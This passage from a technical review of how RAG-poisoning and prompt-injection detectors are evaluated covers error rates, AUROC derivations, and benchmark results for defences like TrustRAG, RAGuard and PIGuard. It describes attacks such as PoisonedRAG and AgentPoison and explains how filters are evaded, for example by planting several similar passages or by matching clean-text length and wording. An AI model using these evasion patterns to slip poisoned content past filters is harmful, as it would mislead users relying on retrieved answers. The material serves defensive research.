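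A rate based on successful attacks also depends on the generator and on the definition of success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, attacked 100 HotpotQA questions with one PoisonedRAG passage each. The attacker's answer appeared in the output for 60 questions, but for 14 of those it had also appeared before the attack. A language model judge classified only 35 of the 100 outputs as endorsing the attacker's answer and nine more as uncertain. Some of the others mentioned the answer only to question it.

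The false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts outputs or tasks. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs, but it flagged at least one clean output in 69.1% of the tasks.

### Five passages for one question

A filter with a TPR of 90% can leave poison in the results for many attacked questions. If it catches each of five poisoned passages independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

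1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If an attacker plants five poisoned passages and the filter detects each one independently, the filter needs a TPR of about 99% per passage to keep the chance that at least one gets through to 5%. One passage may be enough for the attack to succeed. Dahal and Xiong planted five per HotpotQA question, and in all 96 successful attacks, at least one of the five produced the attacker's answer by itself.

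The 41% is only a rough guide, because PoisonedRAG's five passages for a question are probably too alike to be independent. If one of them is fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, the others probably are too.

With five poisoned passages per question and a TPR of 90%, the share of questions with at least one miss can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is 10% if the filter misses all five passages for some questions and none for the rest, and 50% if it never misses more than one per question. If the filter catches 98% of the passages for nine in ten questions but only 18% for the others, its TPR is still 90%, and at least one poisoned passage gets through for 19% of the questions. An evaluator can count these questions directly instead of estimating their share from the TPR.

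### Confidence intervals

A test is also less precise when its passages are not independent. If a filter misses none of n independent poisoned passages, a 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Suppose it misses none of 200 poisoned passages, five for each of 40 questions. Treating the passages as independent gives an upper bound of 1.5%. If the five passages for a question are always caught or missed together, the test has only 40 independent results and the bound is 7.5%.

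The bound of 7.5% holds however strongly the passages are related, as long as the questions are independent. It applies to the share of questions with at least one miss, and the miss rate per passage can't exceed that share when every question has the same number of passages. The dependence between passages for the same question is usually somewhere between none and complete. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 passages are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, which gives a bound of 4.5%.

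If the filter misses some poisoned passages, the evaluator can estimate a 95% interval for the TPR by resampling questions. The evaluator draws 40 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the passages for each, and recalculates the TPR. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This method fails when the filter misses nothing, because every resample then has a TPR of 100% and the interval has no width.

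Questions can also be related to one another. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, each group of ten questions shared a set of planted passages, so they resampled whole groups when comparing defences, which left only ten groups per dataset.

At a fixed FPR, the clean texts also add uncertainty to the TPR because they determine the threshold. Liu lists 585 clean outputs for the AgentDojo comparison, but judging by the counts, these are 195 distinct outputs repeated for three versions of the attack. A 1% limit then allows only one distinct output above the threshold, so one or two unusual outputs can change the TPR a lot. For the Llama model, the TPR is 55.3%, with a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because Liu resampled the outputs individually.

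### One filter against many attacks

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 13 attacks against seven defences. Three of the defences remove passages: a perplexity filter, TrustRAG, and a norm filter, which removes passages whose embedding vectors are unusually long. On Natural Questions, neither the perplexity filter nor the norm filter changed any attack's success rate by more than four percentage points.

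The perplexity filter did more on some other datasets, as these success rates without and with the filter show:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% → 60% | 81% → 83% | 81% → 81% |
| Planted instructions (white-box) | 97% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 93% → 77% |
| CorruptRAG | 89% → 90% | 100% → 98% | 76% → 56% |
| AgentPoison | 99% → 100% | 100% → 57% | 100% → 40% |

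The perplexity filter made no difference to AgentPoison on Natural Questions, although it should have had a good chance of catching the attack, which combines an optimised string of tokens with a command to refuse the question. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general weakness of these filters to the variety of texts in each collection, which makes it hard to find one threshold that suits them all.

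These are attack success rates, and a filter could remove four of five poisoned passages without changing the answer. An unchanged success rate therefore doesn't prove that the TPR was low.

The norm filter had little chance of working in these tests because the benchmark used cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on an embedding's norm. A large norm helps an attacker when the retriever ranks passages by dot product.

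TrustRAG cut the success rate of every attack on Natural Questions to 6% or less, but its FPR was very high. This drawback is clearest in the version of the dataset with 30 extra correct passages per question. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 3% of the questions there with or without TrustRAG, while the share of correct answers fell from 89% to 73% with TrustRAG.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Detectors of planted instructions can be excellent on one test and almost useless on another. Liu measured them on two other benchmarks besides AgentDojo. The first, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and Liu hid instructions in its product names. The second, BIPIA, has instructions inside emails, tables and answers to coding questions. At an FPR of 1% on each benchmark, the TPRs of six of the detectors were:

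| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 means complete agreement and about 0 means no relationship. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.28, which could be chance with only 15 detectors. False-positive rates at the default thresholds were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between those two benchmarks.

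PIGuard probably does well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data. PIGuard still caught 95.1% of the test half, compared with 97.9% of both halves together, so new attack wording made little difference when the surrounding text resembled its training data.

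Training on an attack's wording didn't seem to help PIGuard detect it in a different setting. The instructions that Liu hid in τ-bench came from InjecAgent, a collection of 62 attacks, and PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the training.

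Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The results for Horizon-Labs fit this explanation, since its developers trained it on tool outputs and documents with planted instructions. Liu also found no text from the three benchmarks or InjecAgent in the training data searched. But only two of the detectors had enough public training data for this check, and Liu searched only for exact copies.

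Detectors that look for instructions do worst on plain false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, which screens what an AI agent writes to its long-term memory. Aegis flagged 83.2% of 250 InjecAgent attacks but refused none of 360 false memories, such as a wrong number of playlists. There were three false memories for each of 120 questions, and counting each question as one observation gives a cautious upper bound of 2.5% on Aegis's TPR for this poison.

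The contrast is a little less clear than it looks, because Aegis can flag a memory without refusing it. The 83.2% also overstates how well Aegis recognises instructions, because a check for passwords and other secrets accounted for 155 of the 208 attacks Aegis caught.

### One poisoned passage or five

Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use only the retriever's similarity scores for the top five passages. One measures the gap between the scores, and another their spread. A single PoisonedRAG passage stands out because it usually scores far above clean passages. The detectors classify the passages as a set, and the system declines to answer if a detector flags the set.

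For each dataset, Dahal and Xiong set the thresholds on 500 clean queries for a nominal FPR of 1%. On 200 other clean HotpotQA queries, the gap detector's measured FPR was also 1.0%. They then attacked 100 questions per dataset, using the same thresholds for one and five poisoned passages per question, and counted how many of the attacker's answers each detector would have stopped:

| Detector | HotpotQA, one passage | HotpotQA, five passages | Natural Questions, one passage | Natural Questions, five passages |
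|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The threshold for the gap on HotpotQA was 0.43. Suppose a poisoned passage scores 1.9 and four clean ones score between 1.1 and 1.2. The gap is at least 0.7, so the detector flags the set. If five poisoned passages score between 1.8 and 1.9, no two scores differ by more than 0.1, so the detector does not flag the set. On HotpotQA, poisoned passages filled all five places for every question, leaving no clean passage for comparison.

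Sampling error can't explain the collapse, since the 95% interval is roughly 91% to 99.7% for 59 of 60 and 0% to 4% for 0 of 96. The result was similar when Dahal and Xiong changed the generator, the similarity measure and the length limit for passages. A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem either. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, none of the six detectors they tried stopped more than four of the 96 answers at a nominal FPR of 20%, while flagging sets at random at that rate would have stopped about 19.

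The gap detector can also miss a single passage. In another attack, Dahal and Xiong wrote passages meant to support the attacker's answer only when combined with a genuine passage. The detector stopped 10 of 27 attacker answers with the original retriever and none of 18 with a different one. The TPR of 98% at an FPR of 1% was therefore accurate for one attack, one number of planted passages and one dataset.

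### The choice of clean text

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends just as much on the clean texts in the test. NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words that often appear in planted instructions, tests whether a detector has learned to recognise those words instead of actual attacks. Karunanidhi found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 42.8% of NotInject but only 3.9% of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 6.5% of NotInject and none of Dolly.

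Together with Liu's results, this gives a wide range of FPRs for ProtectAI v2:

| Clean text | FPR | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Dolly | 3.9% | Karunanidhi |
| Synthetic agent memories | 4.0% | Karunanidhi |
| Introductory pages of software projects | 9.8% | Liu |
| BIPIA emails, tables and code | 12.6% | Liu |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | Liu |
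| NotInject | 42.8% | Karunanidhi |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% | Liu |

The FPR for AgentDojo is 30.1% here but 20.0% in the comparison of TPRs, because that comparison left out clean versions of the outputs that an attacker could alter. Liu's counts imply that ProtectAI v2 flagged about 44% of those clean versions. The 20.0% is too favourable because the outputs an attacker could alter are the ones that most need screening.

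NotInject is a stress test, and few collections consist entirely of sentences like those in it. If 2% of an operator's passages resembled NotInject and the rest resembled Dolly, ProtectAI v2 would remove 4.7% of them overall. But it would remove more than two-fifths of the passages on subjects such as computer security, which matters a great deal if users ask about those subjects.

The TPR and FPR also have to come from the same version of a filter. Karunanidhi writes in the summary that Aegis catches 83.2% of InjecAgent's attacks while flagging 1.5% of NotInject. In the detailed results, the full system catches 83.2% of the attacks but flags 3.5% of NotInject. The version that flags 1.5% lacks the final language-model check and catches only 62.0% of the attacks.

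## AUROC and what it leaves out

A TPR measured at an FPR of 1% describes a filter at one operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point that a score allows by plotting the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. The AUROC is the area under this curve. Studies of RAG poisoning rarely report it. Kumar and Sahaym found that only one of the 21 evaluations they examined reported any measure of ranking.

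### Drawing the curve

Suppose a detector gives three poisoned passages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean passages scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold above 0.9 removes nothing. Lowering it past one score at a time gives the points of the curve:

| Threshold just below | Passage newly removed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Poisoned | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Clean | 1/3 | 1/4 |
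| 0.7 | Poisoned | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | Poisoned | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | Clean | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | Clean | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | Clean | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at (0, 0). Each poisoned passage moves it up by 1/3, and each clean one moves it right by 1/4. The area below it consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 1, 1 and 1, so the AUROC is 1/4 × 10/3 = 10/12, or 0.83.

Counting correctly ordered pairs gives the same AUROC. Three poisoned passages and four clean ones form 12 pairs. The poisoned passage that scores 0.9 outranks all four clean ones, and the other two each outrank three, so 10 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

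### Why the area is a probability

Each column under the curve belongs to one clean passage. Its height is the TPR when the threshold reaches that passage, which is the share of poisoned passages that outrank it. With m poisoned passages, n clean ones and no ties, each column is 1/n wide, so:

AUROC = the sum over clean passages of (1/n) × (number of poisoned passages that outrank it / m) = correctly ordered pairs / (m × n)

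The argument also works for continuous score distributions. Let S be the score of a random poisoned passage and C the score of a random clean one. With the threshold at C, the TPR is the probability that S exceeds that value. The FPR at this threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, because a random clean passage is equally likely to have any rank among clean passages. Averaging the TPR over random clean passages is therefore the same as averaging it over all FPRs f, which gives the area:

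AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df = P(S > C)

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) made this result widely known in radiology. Hanley and McNeil stress that it holds whatever the shape of either distribution. They also show that the AUROC equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

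### Ties and coarse scores

When a poisoned and a clean passage have the same score, any threshold removes both or neither. The curve then moves diagonally, and the triangle below the diagonal has half the area of the full rectangle, so each tied pair counts as half. Breaking ties at random gives the same result on average, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines AUROC this way.

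Hanley and McNeil work through an example with many ties. One reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half, so the area was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. The two areas differ because a five-point scale loses some distinctions that a finer one would record.

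They also give a standard error. If A is the AUROC:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random poisoned passages both outrank one random clean passage, and Q₂ is the probability that one random poisoned passage outranks two random clean ones. For the scans, Q₁ was 0.818, Q₂ was 0.831 and the standard error was 0.032, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. The formula assumes independent cases, which five poisoned passages for the same question are not, so resampling whole questions is safer here too.

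Some code counts a tie as a correct ordering, which inflates the AUROC. With this mistake, a detector that gives every passage the same score has an AUROC of 1. According to a formula in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), the AUROC of an uninformative score becomes ½ plus half the probability that two scores tie. A detector that labels passages "high" or "low" by tossing a coin would get 0.75.

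If a filter returns only "keep" or "remove", its ROC curve has one point between the corners, and the area is:

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

A filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% has an AUROC of 0.89 by this formula, and so does one with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 20%. The two filters would behave very differently in use, so it is better to report both rates for such filters.

A score with a few more values has the same limitation. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) explains that a discrete score produces separate ROC points, and that the straight lines between them are only interpolation. No fixed threshold reaches the points on those lines, so a filter would have to remove some of the tied passages at random to reach them.

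Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting the number of distinct score values alongside any result that depends on a threshold. This number is useful but can give false reassurance. On one of the medical tests where all their thresholds gave the same decisions, their learned detector still produced 397 distinct scores. The number of passages that score close to the threshold is more informative.

### Why evaluators use it

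The AUROC needs no threshold, so researchers can compare scores before an operator has decided how many clean passages the filter may wrongly reject. A poorly chosen threshold also can't make a good score look bad.

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence either. If the example had ten copies of each clean passage, 100 of the 120 pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would still be 0.83. This matters for poison filters because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of poison than real traffic.

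The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation (*LxCIM*, 2025). An evaluator can therefore compare a filter that uses perplexity, which might be 40 or 600, with one that uses cosine similarity, which is at most 1. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the reasons for the measure's popularity.

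### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The same invariance means the AUROC can't be used to tell whether a threshold still fits the scores. Suppose the filter in the example removes passages that score above 0.5. It removes two of the three poisoned passages and one of the four clean ones. If a software update then halves every score, the highest becomes 0.45 and the filter removes nothing, but the AUROC is still 0.83. Moving the threshold to 0.25 would restore the earlier decisions.

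A new attack changes the scores of the poison but usually leaves the clean scores unchanged. Suppose the threshold is at the 99th percentile of clean scores, and every passage from the new attack scores at the 97th. Each poisoned passage outranks 97% of the clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.97, but the filter catches none of the poison. Recalibrating on clean passages wouldn't help, since the threshold already gives the intended FPR of 1%. To catch this attack, the operator would have to accept an FPR of slightly more than 3%. Kumar and Sahaym measured real cases in which the AUROC stayed high while the deployed threshold missed nearly all the poison.

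The invariance also requires every passage's score to be transformed in the same way. Suppose one query retrieves a poisoned passage that scores 0.9 and a clean one that scores 0.8, while another retrieves a poisoned passage that scores 0.4 and a clean one that scores 0.3. The ranking is perfect within each query, but the AUROC for all four passages together is 3/4, because the poisoned passage at 0.4 scores below the clean one at 0.8. Subtracting each query's average score would raise it to 1. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* similarly proves that correcting medical test scores for patients' demographic group leaves the ROC curve within each group unchanged, so the correction can change only the pooled curve.

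The pooled AUROC is relevant for a filter that applies one threshold to all queries. For a system that only reorders the passages retrieved for each query, an evaluator should calculate the AUROC for each query and average the results.

### Averaging over rates nobody would use

Because the AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs, 95% of the range it covers lies above an FPR of 5%. FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports the same objection from medicine, and also objects that doctors don't see patients in pairs of one sick and one healthy person, just as a filter doesn't receive passages in pairs of one poisoned and one clean.

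To convert an AUROC into a TPR, one has to assume something about the distributions. A common assumption is that clean and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, with means d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random poisoned score and a random clean one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, which gives:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR at FPR f = Φ(d − z)

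Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is the value that a share f of clean scores exceed. An AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to d = 2.37. At an FPR of 5%, z is 1.64 and the TPR is Φ(0.72), or 77%. At an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33 and the TPR falls to 52%. At 0.1%, the TPR is 24%.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can be very different at low FPRs. Suppose half of the poison scores above every clean passage, and the other half has the same distribution of scores as clean text. The first half wins all of its pairs and the second wins half of them, so the AUROC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. This could happen if half of the test attacks were planted instructions, the other half were plain falsehoods, and the detector recognised only instructions. It would catch half of the poison without removing a single clean passage. A detector with normal scores and the same AUROC would catch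 only about 9% at an FPR of 1%:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, d = 2.37 | 0.953 | 24% | 52% | 77% |
| Normal scores, d = 0.95 | 0.75 | 2% | 8.5% | 24% |
| Half of the poison isolated, the rest random | 0.75 | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| All poison at the 97th percentile of clean scores | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second detector catches more poison than the third only at FPRs above about 27%, where it regains all the area under the curve that it loses to the third at lower FPRs. At an FPR of 1%, the third detector also catches more poison than the fourth, even though the fourth has a much higher AUROC.

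Without any assumption about the distributions, an AUROC says little about a low FPR. The TPR can't fall as the FPR rises. If the TPR is T at an FPR of f, the area to the left of f is at most f × T and the area to the right is at most 1 − f. The area to the right is also at least (1 − f) × T. Rearranging these limits gives:

(AUROC − 1 + f) / f ≤ T ≤ AUROC / (1 − f)

With an AUROC of 0.953, the TPR at an FPR of 5% could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. At an FPR of 1%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 96%.

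Real detectors will often be closer to the normal model than to these extremes. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard's score had an AUROC of 0.953 on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages and caught 78% of them at an FPR of 5%. Their own learned detector had the same AUROC on medical poison padded with shuffled words, but caught 68% at the same FPR. The normal model predicts 77% for both, which is within a point of the first result but nine points above the second. The error could be larger at an FPR of 1%.

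### Partial AUROC

The partial AUROC leaves out the irrelevant part of the curve by measuring only the area up to an acceptable FPR, β. Dividing it by β gives the average TPR over that range. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* expresses the partial area as a probability over pairs of poisoned and clean passages in which the clean passage's score falls within a restricted range. The average TPR is then the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean passage from the highest-scoring fraction β of clean passages.

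The raw area is hard to interpret, because a perfect detector gets β and an uninformative one gets β²/2. A common rescaling, given in *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers*, restores the familiar values of 1 and 0.5:

standardised partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (partial area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

The partial AUROC can separate two detectors with the same full AUROC. For β = 5%, the detector that isolates half of the poison has a partial area of 0.0256 and a standardised value of 0.75. The detector with normal scores has a partial area of 0.0074, which is an average TPR of 15%, and a standardised value of 0.56.

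The result still depends on β. The detector with all poison at the 97th percentile gets 0.69 for β = 5% but 0.50 for β = 1%, the same as a random score. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* also warns that comparisons of partial areas can lack statistical power.

*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example from McClish, who compared one reader's interpretations of CT scans with and without the patients' histories. The difference was statistically significant at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0% to 10%. An operator who knows the maximum acceptable FPR will usually learn more from the TPR at that rate than from the partial AUROC. The partial AUROC is more useful when the limit is uncertain, provided the evaluator chooses β before seeing the results.

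### Precision, recall and prevalence

AUROC is the same whether one passage in two is poisoned or one in a thousand, so it can't show how many of the removed passages are clean. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, warns that people may misjudge a model for this reason when one class is rare.

*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a test has an AUROC of 0.99, but at a prevalence of 1% the rule with the fewest errors never flags anyone. A filter's score has this property if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for clean passages and has density 99x⁹⁸ for poisoned ones. Even the highest score is only 99 times as common among poisoned passages as among clean ones, and clean passages are 99 times as common overall, so no passage is more than 50% likely to be poisoned.

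Such a test can still be useful as a poison filter. The paper calls it useless, but that judgment treats a miss and a false removal as equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false removal, the best threshold is 0.970, which catches 95% of the poisoned passages at a false-positive rate of 3%.

A precision–recall curve brings prevalence in. It plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. With prevalence π:

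precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

A simple estimate of the area under this curve (AUPRC) is the average of the precision at each poisoned passage. In the example of seven passages, the poisoned ones are the first, third and fourth that the filter removes, so the AUPRC is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81. With ten copies of each clean passage, it falls to (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/13) / 3, or 0.47, although the AUROC stays the same. A random score has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its AUPRC is about 0.5 when half of the passages are poisoned and about 0.01 when 1% are.

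For a fixed prevalence, each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision–recall curve. *Resolving power* (2023) cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that the AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) rank two detectors in the same order if one detector's curve is never below the other's. When the curves cross, the two areas can disagree, and the AUPRC is higher for the detector that does better at low FPRs. The detector that isolates half of the poison and the one with normally distributed scores both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a prevalence of 1% the first has an AUPRC of 0.52 and the second about 0.04.

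Despite this advantage, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects some researchers' claim that the AUPRC is generally better when one class is rare. It shows that the AUPRC can favour improvements for the groups in which positive cases are most common. If attackers mostly targeted medical questions, for example, improving the filter on medical passages could raise the AUPRC more than an equal improvement on legal ones. Some operators might want that emphasis, but they should choose it deliberately.

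The AUPRC is also imprecise when a test has few poisoned passages. A larger problem for poison filters is that the test's designer chooses the prevalence, so an AUPRC from a test in which half the passages are poisoned can't predict performance on live traffic. An evaluator can instead report the TPR and FPR and use the formula to calculate precision at several plausible prevalences.

### A classifier with an AUROC of 0.69

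Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) present *RAGuard*, a layered defence that shares its name with the filter by Cheng and colleagues but works differently. It trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower, then looks for passages whose removal changes the generated answer. As a side experiment, the researchers trained a text classifier to distinguish correct passages from versions that a language model had poisoned by adding false statements, reversing key facts or inserting misleading reasoning.

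The classifier's AUROC was practically the same on Natural Questions and on NFCorpus, a medical collection, but its operating points were far apart. The first four rows below are results that Kumar and colleagues report for 5% poisoning, and the last two follow from them:

| | Natural Questions | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| AUPRC | 0.719 | 0.678 |
| TPR (recall) | 22.8% | 49.0% |
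| Precision in the test | 85.1% | 64.9% |
| FPR | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 5.5% | 1.8% |

The false-positive rates are based on the assumption that half of the test passages were poisoned, as they would be if each correct passage were paired with a poisoned version. The reported accuracies of 59.4% and 61.3% fit this assumption.

The classifier's 85% precision on Natural Questions makes it look more cautious than it would be if poisoned passages were rare. If only 1% of passages were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, it would remove about 17 clean passages for every poisoned one and still miss 77% of the poisoned ones.

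The higher AUPRC on Natural Questions suggests that the classifier ranks the most obvious poison better there, even though the AUROC shows no difference. The operating point fits this explanation, since the classifier achieved a TPR of 23% at an FPR of 4%, whereas normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.685 would give about 14%. Some of the rewritten passages are probably easy to recognise, while the others look much like the originals.

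Kumar and colleagues note that the AUPRC on Natural Questions stayed between 0.717 and 0.720 as they raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. But AUPRC depends on the share of poison in the test set, which was half in every test, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would be equally precise at any prevalence.

They also trained classifiers on eight features of each passage, including its rank and how much the answer changed without it. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.814 and an AUPRC of 0.732, compared with 0.571 and 0.377 for logistic regression. The reported error rates imply that about 37% of these test passages were poisoned, so random scores would have had an AUPRC of about 0.37, almost the same as logistic regression. When they describe the network as nearly doubling the AUPRC, they are therefore comparing it with a model that did little better than chance on that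 measure.

The different prevalence also makes the network and the text classifier look more similar than they are. Their AUPRCs on Natural Questions are 0.732 and about 0.72, but the baseline is 0.37 for the network and 0.50 for the text classifier. The AUROCs, 0.814 and 0.69, are a fairer comparison of the rankings. The network still isn't ready to use as a filter, because at its reported operating point it catches 79% of the poisoned passages but removes 42% of the clean ones, and three of its eight features require knowing the correct answer.

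## How the test poison decides the reported result

A filter's TPR and AUROC depend on the poison in the test as well as on the filter. If every poisoned passage has a trait that clean passages lack, a filter can score near-perfectly by recognising that trait alone, and may then fail on poison without it. Kumar and Sahaym call such a trait a construction cue. In their October 2026 preprint, they argue that two cues, a copied question and an unusual length, explain much of the near-perfect detection in published tests. They checked this by removing each cue and rerunning the filters.

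### One set of passages for ten defences

The study uses four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 passages each: Wikipedia text for Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Kumar and Sahaym split each collection's 100 target questions into 40 for training their own detector, 20 for setting thresholds and 40 for testing. They used a single retriever to fetch ten passages for each test question and ran every defence on the same ten. Differences between the defences' results therefore can't come from differences in retrieval, whereas they can when each research group tests its own filter on its own system.

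The poison comes from four families of attack. PoisonedRAG plants five false passages per question, CorruptRAG plants one, HijackRAG plants instructions, and a jamming attack plants blocking passages. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the study uses the texts that Zou and colleagues released. The poison for the other 15 combinations of attack and collection comes from fixed templates based on the published attacks. Most of the detailed results are for PoisonedRAG.

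The ten defences are eight systems. Seven are re-implementations of published methods: a perplexity filter, RAGuard, DRS, the clustering stage of TrustRAG, RAGDefender, a contradiction filter and a filter for near-duplicates. The eighth is the learned detector, a neural network that Kumar and Sahaym count three times because they ran it with three thresholds. One threshold also depends on the passage's source, and they don't treat its result as detection because the source label identifies poison perfectly in these tests. The figures below for the learned detector use its simplest threshold, a probability of 0.5.

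### Measuring the poison before running a filter

Two measurements describe a poison set without any detector. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean passages.

In the Natural Questions collection, the 5th and 95th percentiles of clean passage length are 8 and 195 words, so a PoisonedRAG passage of 37 words is well inside the range. In the legal collection, every clean passage has exactly 150 words, because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into pieces of that size. Any other length is outside the range, so a low overlap reflects the collection more than the attack. Kumar and Sahaym therefore also report the clean spread, which is the 95th percentile divided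 by the 5th.

| PoisonedRAG passages | Containment | Length overlap | Median words | Clean spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37 | 24.4 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 42 | 2.6 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 46 | 5.6 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, question deleted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 28 | 24.4 |

Containment is 1.00 in all four collections because the attacks copy the question by design. One example CorruptRAG passage from Zhang and colleagues opens with "What century do we live in?"

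The length cue is more accidental, because it comes from a setting an attacker can easily change. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about 30 words. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems under poisoning, instead asks GPT-5.2 for 80 to 120 words that match the tone, style and detail of genuine passages. Even passages of that length could stand out in a collection of much longer or shorter texts.

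### Two detectors that each use one feature

To show how much each cue helps detection, Kumar and Sahaym built two simple detectors. The length check scores a passage as −log(1 + number of words), so shorter passages are rated more suspicious. The question check gives a passage 1 if it contains the question and 0 otherwise, and breaks ties by adding a smaller amount for the share of the question's words that appear in the passage.

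The table compares them with the eight systems on PoisonedRAG's attack. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the FPR at the threshold that the defence used:

| Defence | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question check | 0% / 2.5% | 0% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 29.8% | 7.7% / 2.9% |
| Length check | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% |
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% | 55.1% / 0% |
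| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 0% / 11.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 7.8% / 10.8% |
| DRS | 85.4% / 15.4% | 70.0% / 3.5% | 83.3% / 9.4% | 81.6% / 12.8% |
| TrustRAG (clustering) | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% | 0.4% / 14.7% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 0% / 5.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% | 33.9% / 2.9% |
| Near-duplicates | 67.8% / 0.5% | 49.6% / 0% | 78.8% / 15.0% | 34.3% / 0% |
| Contradictions | 93.5% / 45.8% | 100% / 18.5% | 96.1% / 53.2% | 79.3% / 50.7% |
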